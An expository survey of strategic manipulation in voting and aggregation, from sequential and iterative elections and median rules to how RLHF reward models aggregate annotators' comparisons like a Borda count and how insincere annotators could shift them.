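A committee member halfway through a roll call has heard the earlier votes but often knows little about what the remaining members want. In *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012) ask what such a voter can guarantee. The voter knows which later voters, if any, are partners who share its preferences. For a given option d, they ask whether the voter can cast a ballot that, with its partners' help, ensures that d or an option it prefers to d is among the winners, however the other remaining members vote. The voter can find the best result it can guarantee by checking each option in turn, starting with its favourite. If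 the voter is last and d is its favourite, this is the ordinary manipulation problem that Bartholdi and colleagues solved with their greedy method.

Choosing a vote only by what it guarantees can lead a voter to choose poorly. In the three-voter example, voter 1 can guarantee nothing, because the other two could together elect any option. Voter 1 needs to know their preferences to see that it should vote for B.

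The hiring committee from earlier shows another limitation of comparing ballots only by the results they guarantee. Its first four ballots gave A 7 points, B 9, C 5 and D 3 under Borda. The fifth member ranks the options A>B>C>D, and a sixth, about whom nothing is known, votes last. Whether the fifth member votes sincerely or submits A>D>C>B, the worst possible result is B, because the sixth may rank B first and A last. The two ballots are therefore equal by this comparison. Yet with alphabetical tie-breaking, A wins with 12 of the 24 possible last ballots after the sincere vote and with 18 after the lie, and the lie never makes the result worse.

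Finding the guarantee can be much harder than finding a last voter's best ballot. The last voter needs only one ballot that works. An earlier voter needs a ballot that leaves the next partner with a workable ballot however the opponents in between vote, and that partner's ballot must do the same for the partner after, and so on to the end of the order. The problem has the same structure as deciding who can force a win in a board game. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that for some rules it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. If the number of manipulators still to vote is fixed, the difficulty rises with that number.

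The rule in their proof is artificial, although its winner is easy to compute. It reads a logical formula from a candidate's name, uses the ballots to set the formula's variables to true or false, and elects everybody or nobody depending on whether the formula is true. The problem is easy under several ordinary rules. It is easy for plurality even when votes have different weights. It is also easy for rules in which each voter approves exactly k options or vetoes exactly k, provided all votes have equal weight.

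The method for k approvals is to simulate the rest of the vote. An option is acceptable if the manipulators like it at least as much as d. Each manipulator approves the acceptable options that already have the most approvals, then gives any leftover approvals to the unacceptable options with the fewest. Each opponent does the reverse. The manipulators can force success exactly when they succeed in this simulation.

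Partners can't always agree on their ballots in advance. Suppose each voter approves two of four options, no option has any approvals yet, and one opponent votes before one partner, who wants A to at least tie for first. If the opponent approves B and C, the partner has to approve A and D, but if the opponent approves B and D, the partner has to approve A and C. Under a single veto, however, the current manipulator can decide all of the coalition's votes at once.

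Weighted votes make most positional rules hard. Among those with a fixed number of options, only rules that give the same points to every place below first remain easy, so weighted Borda is already hard with three options. Weighted veto is hard too, but Hemaspaandra and colleagues place it far below PSPACE. Even weighted plurality becomes hard, with as few as two options, if the manipulator's option has to win alone, because the opponents can then succeed by forcing a tie. Checking whether they can may require deciding whether a list of weights splits into two groups of equal total weight.

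When everyone knows the order of voting, manipulating an unweighted Borda vote is computationally hard in general, because the problem includes the case of two manipulators who vote last, which Davies and colleagues proved NP-hard. But with only four options and equally weighted votes, a program can work backward through the possible totals, as in a Stackelberg game.

Sometimes even the order of the remaining voters is unknown, and a coalition wants a plan that works for any order. This makes the general problem easier, because the coalition only has to plan for the worst case, in which all its members vote before all their opponents. Members who vote later can only learn more, so a plan that succeeds in that case succeeds in every other order.

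### Answering one question at a time

An organiser can ask voters to compare two options at a time, rather than collect a whole ballot from each in turn, and stop when the winner is certain. *Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) studies this procedure under the Borda count. Before each question, the organiser tells the voter which options can still win. Voters can't withdraw an answer. If a voter says they prefer A to B and B to C, the organiser infers that they prefer A to C. A contradiction would expose a liar, so every lie has to fit some complete ranking that also fits the voter's earlier answers.

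Each voter in the model keeps a ranking in mind, initially its true one, and bases its answers on it. When asked a question, the voter looks for rankings that would reverse its answer and are consistent with the answers already given. Of these, it considers only the ones that require the fewest swaps of pairs from its current ranking. It adopts one only if the change is a safe manipulation, assuming the other voters answer truthfully.

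Naamani-Dery and colleagues prove that a change is safe if and only if it keeps the options that can still win in the same order, doesn't reduce the distance between any two neighbours among them, and increases at least one such distance. The voter never lies about the order of two options that can both still win, but moves options that can't win between them, which is what burying does on a complete ballot.

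An honest answer early in the process can rule out a useful lie later. Suppose a voter's true ranking is A>B>C>D, and only B and C can still win. When asked to compare A and D, the voter can claim to prefer D and adopt the ranking B>D>A>C. This puts both hopeless options between B and C and raises B's lead over C on the voter's ballot from one point to three. But if the voter already said that it prefers A to B, while A still had a chance, the closest ranking that puts D above A is D>A>B>C. B is then only one point ahead of C, so the lie no longer helps and the voter tells the truth.

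The voter can find the best lie without searching every ranking. In the closest ranking that reverses an answer, the two options in the question are always next to each other, and the other options move only as far as the new answer and earlier answers require. The voter can therefore try each possible position for the pair, count the swaps and apply the three-part test. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of options, so it remains manageable even when there are many.

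The experiments used four sets of real rankings (one of sushi, one of T-shirt designs and two of university courses), with 7 to 11 options and 4 to 100 voters. Every voter lied whenever the method found a suitable lie. On average, voters lied on 0.3 per cent of questions in three of the data sets and 0.5 per cent in the fourth. The highest rate in any setting was 1.14 per cent, with four voters and randomly chosen questions.

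Naamani-Dery and colleagues conclude that publishing the list of possible winners is quite safe. Lies were rare in their experiments, but when the organiser chose questions at random, they still changed the winner in 9 to 16 per cent of elections, depending on the data set. Lying had less effect when the questions focused on the current leader. The voters were also unusually cautious. They told only lies that could not hurt them and always made the smallest possible change, so the experiments don't show what bolder voters could achieve.

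Since voters in this model never lie about two possible winners, an organiser can protect the result by asking about such pairs while any remain. This "careful" approach significantly reduced the number of lies and changed winners when the organiser otherwise chose questions at random. It tended to make the process longer when questions focused on the leader.

### Ballots that voters can revise

If voters can keep changing their ballots, the last voter isn't fixed in advance. In the usual model of repeated voting, everyone starts with a sincere vote. One voter at a time then changes their ballot to get a winner they prefer, until nobody wants to make another change. In the three-voter example, the sincere votes tie and A wins. Voter 2 then switches from B to C, C wins, and neither of the others can get a winner they prefer by changing their vote. These voters elect A if they vote sincerely,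 B if they vote openly in the order 1, 2, 3, and C if they can revise their votes.

Baumeister, Selker and Wilczynski, in *Manipulation of Opinion Polls to Influence Iterative Elections*, report that iterative voting always ends under plurality and veto if voters know the current totals and follow simple rules, such as switching to the best option they can elect. They mainly study voters who rely on an opinion poll and see only a few other people's votes. Whoever publishes the poll can then change the result without casting a vote.

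In one of their examples, six people vote under veto, where the option with the fewest vetoes wins. Five of them like A best, and the sincere vetoes are none for A, one for B, two for C and three for D. The sixth voter likes C best, A second and B least, and has vetoed B. Given a true poll, this voter keeps that veto, because moving it would elect B. The pollster instead falsely announces three vetoes for B, one for C and two for D. The voter now thinks it is safe to veto A, expecting C to win on a tie-break, but the switch leaves B with no vetoes. One other voter reacts to the change, but B still wins.

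A false poll can't contradict any vote that a voter has seen. Even so, working out whether a suitable one exists can be NP-hard when there are many candidates.

### The order in which options appear

The order in which people see the options can also affect a vote, even if everyone is sincere. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) models voters who go through a list and approve each option that is acceptable and better than everything they have approved so far. Suppose two voters prefer A to B, three prefer B to A, and all five find both acceptable. If each voter sees their favourite first, they approve only that, and B wins by 3 to 2. If all five see A before B, the three who prefer B approve both, and A wins by 5 to 3.

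They prove that no rule based on approval ballots is immune to this unless it always gives the same result, whatever the ballots. If a voter finds every option acceptable and likes A best, the organiser can get them to submit any ballot that includes A by showing the options on that ballot first, from worst to best. An immune rule must therefore treat all ballots that include A alike, and do the same for every other option. The ballots {A} and {B} must then each be equivalent to {A, B}, and so to each other. Extending this to every ballot and every voter leaves only one possible result.

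Voters in this model report what they think at the time, so they aren't manipulating anything, but the person who sets the order can exploit the effect. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou show that an organiser who knows nothing about the voters' preferences can't do this without risk under rules that meet two mild unanimity conditions, but that even limited knowledge of which options voters find acceptable, or which they like best, can be enough. As evidence that real evaluators behave similarly, they cite a 2025 study by Radbruch and Schiprowski, which used nearly random assignments of candidates to evaluators and time slots and found that a candidate's assessment fell when the same evaluator saw better candidates.

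## Averages, medians and full rankings

The rules discussed so far mostly pick one option from a list. A group may instead need a number, such as a budget or a forecast, or a full ranking of the options. The last participant still works out the option set and chooses from it, but the possible gain from lying depends heavily on the procedure.

### Averages

Suppose five people set a number between 0 and 10 by averaging their reports. Four have reported 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the fifth wants the result to be 6. A sincere report gives 26/5 = 5.2, while a report of 10 gives 30/5, which is exactly 6. In general, if the other n−1 reports add up to T, the last participant obtains a mean of t by reporting

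n·t − T,

provided the scale includes that number. Here it is 5 × 6 − 20 = 10, the top of the scale. The option set runs from 4 to 6, so someone who wanted 8 would also report 10 and would have to settle for 6.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that anyone who finds the mean too high or too low has a reason to misreport, unless their sincere report is already at the end of the scale. But the gain is often small. With 100 participants, one report can move the mean by at most a tenth of a point on this scale. Under the Borda count, by contrast, one ballot usually can't change the winner.

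A participant doesn't have to report last to exaggerate in the right direction, but one who can't see the other reports may overshoot. If the other four had reported 5, 6, 6 and 6, a report of 10 would have brought the mean to 6.6, which is further from the participant's true preference of 6 than the 5.8 that a sincere report would have produced.

When everyone exaggerates, the extreme reports partly cancel out. Suppose the five people want 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and they report 0, 2.5, 2.5, 10 and 10. The mean is 5, and nobody can bring it closer to what they want by changing only their own report. The two people who want 5 already have it, and the other three are already reporting the lowest or highest number the scale allows.

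The same problem arises when people vote on how to divide a budget. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025), which examines how a blockchain network rewards past projects, gives an example with two voters and two projects. One voter wants a split of 75 to 25 per cent and the other wants 0 to 100, so the mean is 37.5 to 62.5. If the first voter asks for 100 to 0 instead, the mean becomes 50 to 50, which is closer to what that voter wants.

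### Why the median resists manipulation

If the five people in the first example use the median, the result is 5 whether the last participant reports 6 or 10. The two middle reports among the other four are both 5, so the option set contains only 5. If the others had reported 3, 4, 7 and 8, the option set would contain every value from 4 to 7. A report within that interval becomes the result, and a report outside it gives the nearer endpoint.

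A sincere report is therefore always best for a participant with single-peaked preferences, who likes results less the further they move from the participant's ideal in either direction. If the interval contains the ideal, a sincere report produces it. Otherwise, a sincere report produces the nearer end of the interval, which is the best result available. Results may worsen faster in one direction than the other, so someone whose ideal is 6 may prefer 9 to 5.

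A group can't gain by lying together either. If the median is 5, people who want a higher result have already reported more than 5. Raising the median would require help from someone who wants 5 or less, and that person would be worse off.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 which rules offer this protection. In Yoshimura's version of the result, a rule for single-peaked preferences treats everyone alike, respects unanimous wishes and is strategy-proof exactly when it takes the median of the n reports and n−1 fixed ballots. Putting every fixed ballot at the bottom of the scale selects the lowest report, and putting half at each end gives the ordinary median. With five participants, a scale of 0 to 10 and fixed ballots at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the rule gives the same result as averaging when everyone reports strategically. In the example where everyone exaggerated, both methods give 5, but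 the median with fixed ballots does so with sincere reports.

When the number of participants is even, people commonly define the median as the average of the two middle reports, which removes its protection against manipulation. Suppose three reports are 4, 5 and 8, and the last participant wants 6. A sincere report gives (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5, but a report of 7 gives (5 + 7)/2 = 6. Always choosing the lower of the two middle reports avoids this.

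The median also limits the damage from careless or absurd reports. Dietrich and List recall Francis Galton's 1907 account of a contest in which around 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. A single guess of a million pounds would have raised the mean by about 1,250 pounds but barely changed the median.

### Where the median fails

Not all preferences are single-peaked. Suppose a town can spend 0, 5 or 10 million on a railway. One councillor thinks 10 million would build a useful line, 5 million would build a useless one, and spending nothing is better than wasting money. The other two councillors report 0 and 5. If the first councillor truthfully reports 10, the median is 5, their last choice. If they report 0 instead, the median is 0. As an earlier section explained, such a lie is safe only if the participant knows roughly half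 of the other reports, but a participant who reports last knows them all.

When the number of voters is odd and at least three, any voter whose strict ranking isn't single-peaked can have a reason to lie under the median. Such a ranking always contains two options on the same side of the favourite, with the nearer one ranked below the further one. If these two are the ends of the option set, the range of outcomes the voter can bring about given the other reports, a sincere report produces the nearer one, and the voter does better by reporting the further one. Yoshimura cites a 2016 comparison in which Arribillaga and Massó, for this reason, place the ordinary median among the most manipulable rules in its family.

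A group deciding several issues can take a separate median for each. This remains strategy-proof if preferences on each issue are single-peaked and don't depend on the results for the others. But people can now gain by lying together. Suppose three people each want to spend one million on their own project and nothing on the other two. If they report honestly, each project's median is zero. If all three report a third of a million for every project, each project gets that amount, which is closer to each person's ideal in straight-line distance.

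Separate medians can also contradict one another. Dietrich and List give an example of three experts forecasting an economy:

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

Each expert's GDP forecast is the product of the other two figures, but the median GDP forecast is not the product of the other two medians, which is 106 thousand times 26 million, or 2,756 billion. The panel could restore consistency by calculating GDP from the other two medians. But if Expert 1 cares only about the GDP figure, Expert 1 would then have a reason to lie. By reporting 27.36 million workers instead of 25 million, Expert 1 raises the median number of workers to 27.36 million and the panel's GDP forecast to 2,900 billion.

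Budget shares raise a similar problem because they must add up to 100 per cent. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* considers a rule that takes the median share for each project and rescales the results to fit the budget. A voter can manipulate this rule because changing the median for one project also changes the rescaled shares of the others. The paper proves that two other rules, called Independent Markets and Majoritarian Phantom, are strategy-proof when voters judge a budget by its total difference from their ideal shares. Both rules add artificial votes to the real ones and move the artificial votes until the medians add up to the whole budget.

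### Averaging moral preferences

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked millions of people whom an autonomous vehicle should save in an unavoidable accident. In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way to turn such answers into a policy. They describe each outcome as a list of features, such as the number and ages of the people saved. A program estimates the weight each person gives to each feature from their answers, then averages the weights across the population. The vehicle chooses the outcome with the higher weighted score.

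Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study this method in a population made up of a majority and a minority. The minority is a share α < 1/2 of the population, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. Each group reports its weights as an arrow of length 1, and the direction of the average arrow determines the vehicle's choices. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, two arrows 90 degrees apart lead to different choices in half of them, and opposite arrows do so in all of them.

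Even if both groups are sincere, the minority gets its way in less than a share α of the disputed cases. Averaging places the result closer to the majority's arrow than the groups' sizes would suggest, and the effect grows as the groups' views diverge. With a minority of 30 per cent, the model gives these shares of disputed cases to the minority:

| Angle between the groups | Both sincere | Minority responds to a sincere majority | Equilibrium |
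|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 28% | 42% | 0% |
| 90° | 26% | 28% | 0% |
| 150° | 13% | 17% | 0% |

The third column shows what the minority gains by misrepresenting its preferences when it reports last and the majority has reported sincerely. The minority's best arrow is at right angles to the resulting average, and turns that average away from the majority's report by arcsin(α/(1−α)), or about 25 degrees here.

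Because the majority has more weight, it can tilt its report far enough to cancel the minority's sideways pull. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can therefore make the average match its own true preferences. This means the majority must win every disputed case in any equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing only its own report. The minority's report is then at right angles to the majority's true arrow, and the majority's report tilts away from the minority by the same 25 degrees.

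Feffer and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists exactly when the angle between the groups' true arrows is less than

180° − arcsin(α/(1−α)).

The limit is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30 per cent and about 125 degrees for a minority of 45 per cent. Beyond the limit, the majority tilts its report so far round the circle that the minority would do better to pull the average the other way. The majority would then tilt in the opposite direction, and the minority would switch sides again.

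When an equilibrium exists, the minority gains nothing from reporting last if the majority anticipates its response, because the majority can report its equilibrium arrow first and the minority's best response will then produce the majority's preferred policy.

The model considerably simplifies real preferences. People within a group don't all agree, and in the Moral Machine they answered questions about particular accidents instead of reporting weights directly. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that individuals could produce the same results without coordinating if they knew the direction of the average and the group sizes, but they don't test whether people would do this.

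Replacing the average with a median doesn't help this minority. More than half the reports are identical, so taking the median of each weight separately gives the majority the weights it wants, even when everyone reports sincerely. The geometric median instead selects the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, but Feffer and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that it is not strategy-proof in general.

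### Shortlists

A participant may misreport to affect who reaches a shortlist even if it can't determine the eventual winner. An example adapted from Sinay and Gonen uses Proportional Approval Voting, described earlier, to choose two of three candidates. Two voters approve only A, one approves only B, and two approve only C. The last voter likes both A and B. If that voter approves both, A and C win with 5 points, against 4.5 for A and B and 4 for B and C. If the voter approves only B, all three pairs have 4 points, and an alphabetical tie-break selects A and B.

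Participants can also gain by claiming a preference they don't have. Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, describes a committee of three that uses the Borda count to choose two finalists from three proposals. Tied proposals share the points for their places, and an alphabetical tie-break settles equal totals. Two members report B>C>A and C>A>B. The last member considers A and B equally good and C worse:

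| Last member's report | A | B | C | Finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B tied, then C (sincere) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | B and C |
| A>B>C | 3 | 3 | 3 | A and B |

By claiming to prefer A, the member moves half a point to A from B, which has points to spare. This replaces C with a proposal the member likes better. Claiming to prefer B would have left A in last place, so the member has to know which proposal needs the extra support.

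Fang proposes a condition that would rule out this reward. If members replace some strict preferences with ties, the group's ranking may also turn strict preferences into ties, but it may not introduce a new strict preference or reverse one. With three or more options, no rule satisfies this condition for all rankings with ties (excluding complete indifference) while treating members alike and adopting any ranking they all share. Fang finds such a rule for single-peaked preferences over three options. It places the nine possible rankings in a line and takes the median of the members' rankings, adding a fixed ballot at the middle of the line if the number of members is even.

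### Full rankings, and what counts as better

The hiring committee from earlier could use its Borda totals to rank all four applicants. With the fifth member's sincere ballot, A>B>C>D, the committee's ranking is B>A>C>D. The member can change it to A>B>C>D, their own true ranking, by burying B and submitting A>C>D>B.

It is sometimes unclear whether a new ranking is better. Suppose someone's true ranking is A>B>C, and the group may adopt either B>C>A or C>A>B. A person who cares most about who comes first would choose B>C>A, while one who wants A as high as possible would choose C>A>B. A ballot doesn't contain enough information to determine which result the voter prefers, so any claim that a lie helps the voter needs a definition of which results are better. The same problem arises when someone who prefers A>B>C>D has to compare a shortlist of A and D with one of B and C.

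*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) uses the Kemeny distance, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings order differently. A participant prefers whichever result is closer to the participant's true ranking, so the two results in the last example are equally good. Under this definition, a rule that treats voters alike and respects unanimous preferences between two options cannot be strategy-proof if there are at least five options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. The proof relies on a computer search, which showed for the base case of two voters and five options that a logical formula with nearly 60 million clauses has no solution.

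The theorem doesn't cover every case. Lederer found that suitable strategy-proof rules exist for four options and three or five voters. The Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots, is also strategy-proof for three or fewer options if it breaks ties suitably.

With four options, a voter can benefit from a small lie even under the Kemeny rule. In Lederer's example, five voters submit ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB, and the result is DABC. If the fourth voter swaps B and C on their ballot, the result becomes CDAB. That voter's true ranking then disagrees with the result on three pairs instead of four, and their second choice, C, moves from last place to first.

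Lederer also compares how many pairs a voter can get in the right order by lying with how many they get by being sincere. Under positional scoring rules with at least three options, this ratio has no upper limit, because a voter who gets no pairs right by being sincere can sometimes get some right by lying. The gain can be large under Borda, as a two-voter version of one of his examples shows. Two voters rank ten options in opposite orders, so all ten tie, and the tie-break follows the second voter's ranking. If the first voter is sincere, they get none of the 45 pairs right. If they move their favourite down to sixth place, the next five options each gain a point and finish ahead of the four that the voter ranks lowest, which puts 20 pairs in the order the voter wants.

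For ten options, the worst-case ratio under the Kemeny rule is between 35 and 45. It is 8 under the Minimal Compromise rule, which orders options by the worst place that any voter gives them. How manipulable a rule is can depend on how a better ranking is defined. Lederer cites a 2014 result by Bossert and Sprumont that the Kemeny rule is strategy-proof if a lie counts as profitable only when it produces a ranking between the voter's true ranking and the one an honest vote would have produced.

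No such definition is needed when a ranking serves only to decide something else. *Strategic Voting in the Context of Stable-Matching of Teams* (Schmerler, Hazon and Kraus, 2022) considers student teams that use Borda to rank professors. An algorithm then uses these rankings and the professors' rankings of the teams to match each team with a professor who will supervise it. A student can judge any false ballot by which professor the team gets.

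If the teams propose in the matching process, a student who knows all the other rankings can efficiently find a lie that works or establish that none exists. The student starts with the team's current ranking and checks which professor the team would get. If that professor ranks above the one the student wants, the student moves that professor to just below the preferred one and checks again, repeating this until the team would get the preferred professor or it is clear that it can't. If it can, the student submits a ballot with the preferred professor first and all the professors who were moved at the bottom, with those who have the highest Borda totals last. If this ballot doesn't work, no other ballot will.

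## Learning an AI system's reward from many people's comparisons

Chatbot developers also collect people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people, called annotators, to compare responses. They use these comparisons to train a program, called a reward model, to score responses, and then use the scores to train the chatbot.

### From comparisons to a reward

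An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. The reward model gives each response x a number r(x), and training adjusts these numbers to fit the answers. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that someone prefers a to b:

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each response a 50 per cent chance of being picked, while a lead of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73 per cent chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The loss for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the response the annotator picked. An 88 per cent prediction has a loss of 0.13 if it is right and 2.1 if it is wrong. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise the total loss.

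The formula is based on a single set of rewards plus random noise. If three annotators in five prefer B to A, the split is modeled as one person's uncertainty, because the loss doesn't include who gave which answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The harm to the poorer students is much larger than the small benefit to the majority.

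They also tested the effect of pooling judgements made by different criteria. They trained one reward model on judgements of which response was more helpful, one on judgements of which was less harmful, and one on both sets. Each model then scored pairs of responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful content. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response in 52 per cent of pairs, the harmlessness model in 4 per cent and the combined model in 25 per cent.

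### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned rewards rank the options by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each option any value.

Write p(a, c) for the share of comparisons between a and c that a wins, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) for the Bradley–Terry formula as a function of the difference in rewards. At the lowest loss, changing r(a) slightly makes no difference, so the derivative is zero. For every option a, this gives

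Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over all the other options c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually has, both measured per round of comparisons. If a has a higher reward than b, the model predicts that a does better than b against every third option and also beats b more often than not. Its predicted total is therefore higher, and so is its actual total, which is its Borda count up to a change of scale. An option that wins every comparison would need an infinite reward, so the theorem also covers training with a penalty on large rewards.

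Suppose the five members of the hiring committee from earlier are annotators, and each compares all six pairs of the four options. Each option then takes part in 15 comparisons. The rewards below come from solving the equation above:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, all sincere | 10/15 | 11/15 | 6/15 | 3/15 |
| Reward | 0.59 | 0.84 | −0.34 | −1.10 |
| Win rate, fifth member buries B | 10/15 | 9/15 | 7/15 | 4/15 |
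| Reward | 0.55 | 0.33 | −0.10 | −0.77 |

The fifth annotator lies in only two of six answers, those comparing B with C and B with D. The answer comparing A with B is still true.

A dishonest annotator can give comparisons that don't fit any ranking, which a ranked ballot wouldn't allow. Suppose the option with the most wins is chosen, ties go to A, and three annotators have given A three wins and B, C and D five each. The last annotator can bring A to six wins by preferring it to every rival, but if the answers follow a ranking, one rival gets two more wins and finishes with seven. If the annotator instead prefers B to C, C to D and D to B, each rival gets only one more win, and A wins a four-way tie.

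Developers can't replace Borda with just any voting rule, because some rules need information that pooled comparisons don't contain. The ballots BAC and CAB split every pair one to one, as do ABC and CBA, but plurality produces a tie between B and C for the first two ballots and between A and C for the other two. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only positional scoring rule, apart from changes of scale, that pooled win rates determine. Pairwise-majority rules such as Copeland can also use these rates.

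### Near-duplicates, uneven sampling and small samples

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery (2025)* gives an example in which five people choose a colour. From best to worst, two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward although a majority likes blue best.

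With the same numbers, suppose red and green are near-duplicates, green being a slightly clumsier version of red. Without green, blue beats red 3 to 2. Adding green gives red five more wins and blue only three, so red leads 7 to 6 in total wins. Anyone who can add responses to the data can therefore promote an answer by adding worse versions of it, without giving any false comparisons.

Showing an existing response more often has a similar effect. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that copying an option many times is equivalent to drawing it more often. If green is drawn g times as often as each of the other colours, red's weighted score is 2 + 5g and blue's is 3 + 3g. Red gets the higher reward only if g is more than one half.

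When some pairs are compared more often than others, rewards may not follow win rates. An option that wins half its comparisons against strong rivals can get a higher reward than one that wins most of its comparisons against weak ones. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The site ranks models with the same formula and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

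With 100 comparisons per option, each win rate has a standard error between 4 and 5 percentage points. The sincere win rates of A and B differ by less than 7 points, so sampling error alone could change which one appears to be ahead.

A real reward model also has to score responses to prompts that no annotator has seen, so it can't set each reward separately. What it learns from one prompt affects its scores on others, so a dishonest comparison on one prompt can distort rewards elsewhere. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training (2025)* adds up Borda scores across questions to show how ranks can mislead when a system has to choose one strategy for all of them. One strategy comes first on two questions and last on the third, for 4 points. Another comes second on all three, for 3 points. Borda selects the first even though the second has higher total utility, which can happen if the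 first fails badly on the third question.

### When burying stops paying

The final stage of RLHF trains the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards, but also penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is a number λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the responses have changed. The best trade-off gives each response x a probability proportional to

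π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/λ),

where π₀(x) is its probability under the starting model. The chatbot therefore doesn't always give the response with the highest reward.

This can remove the reason to bury a rival. Suppose the starting model gives each of the committee's four options a probability of 25 per cent, and the fifth annotator values A at 3, B at 2, C at 1 and D at 0. With the rewards calculated above, the results are:

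| Penalty and answers | A | B | C | D | Average value to the fifth annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1, sincere | 8% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 2.08 |
| λ = 0.1, B buried | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 2.90 |
| λ = 1, sincere | 35% | 45% | 14% | 6% | 2.08 |
| λ = 1, B buried | 39% | 31% | 20% | 10% | 1.98 |

With a weak penalty, the lie makes A the usual response, but with a strong one, most of the probability that B loses goes to C and D, which the annotator likes less.

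Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe conditions under which pooled RLHF is fully strategy-proof. In their model, the system chooses between two options at a time, picking each with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. They prove that this has the same effect on everyone's welfare as copying the choice of a randomly drawn annotator on each question. An annotator whose choice might be copied has no reason to give a false one. In the committee example, the system's choices are worth 1.93 (58/30) to the fifth annotator if everyone is sincere, and 1.83 (55/30) if that annotator buries B.

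The proof assumes that utilities are linear in known features, that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, and that annotators always pick the response they prefer. If honest answers are noisy, an annotator who slightly prefers B to C, and so picks B 60 per cent of the time, does better by always picking B. More importantly, the system must reproduce the split among annotators. If a developer trains hard for high rewards, or generates many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, the system comes closer to choosing a single Borda winner, and annotators can again gain by burying.

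Copying random annotators can also reduce total welfare. If a small group feels strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, the system usually follows the majority, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. The loss was limited when they calculated it from real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, traffic dilemmas and chatbot responses. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 annotators, some people would still have been better off with a system that chose at random.

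### What sincere comparisons can lose

Gölz and colleagues study how badly RLHF can serve its users on average even if nobody lies. They measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted system could achieve to the average utility of the trained system. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities multiplied by a number β. At β = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of comparisons.

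Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, RLHF selects the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most

((β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β))²,

or 6.4 at β = 5. Without the square, the expression gives 2.5, and no rule can guarantee a lower distortion when there are many options and each user makes only one comparison. Maximal lotteries, a rule that chooses probabilities for the options so that no alternative would beat the result more than half the time on average, achieves this minimum. Some loss is unavoidable because a comparison reveals little about how much a user cares. Once a user is nearly certain to pick a response, caring about it even more hardly changes the data.

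Requiring the system to stay near the starting model can make RLHF much worse. Suppose a response c appears in almost every comparison, but the starting model almost never produces it. Most users like c best and get a little value from a and none from b, while a tiny minority values only b. Annotators compare a and b almost only with c, and the minority's support can make b win slightly more of these comparisons than a. RLHF then gives b a higher reward than a. Because the system must stay near the starting model, it can rarely produce c, so training moves it from a to b, and most users get nothing. In such examples, distortion grows exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, which applies the idea of maximal lotteries to training, keeps its distortion at 2.5 for β = 5, however close the system must stay to the starting model.

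*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should draw on voting theory when deciding how to combine people's judgements. It is less clear which rule would best resist lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that Condorcet rules are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging. Durand's results on large coalitions support this, but Berker and colleagues found that a single lie can have the same effect as far more honest votes under a Condorcet rule than under Borda.

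### Training methods that resist lying

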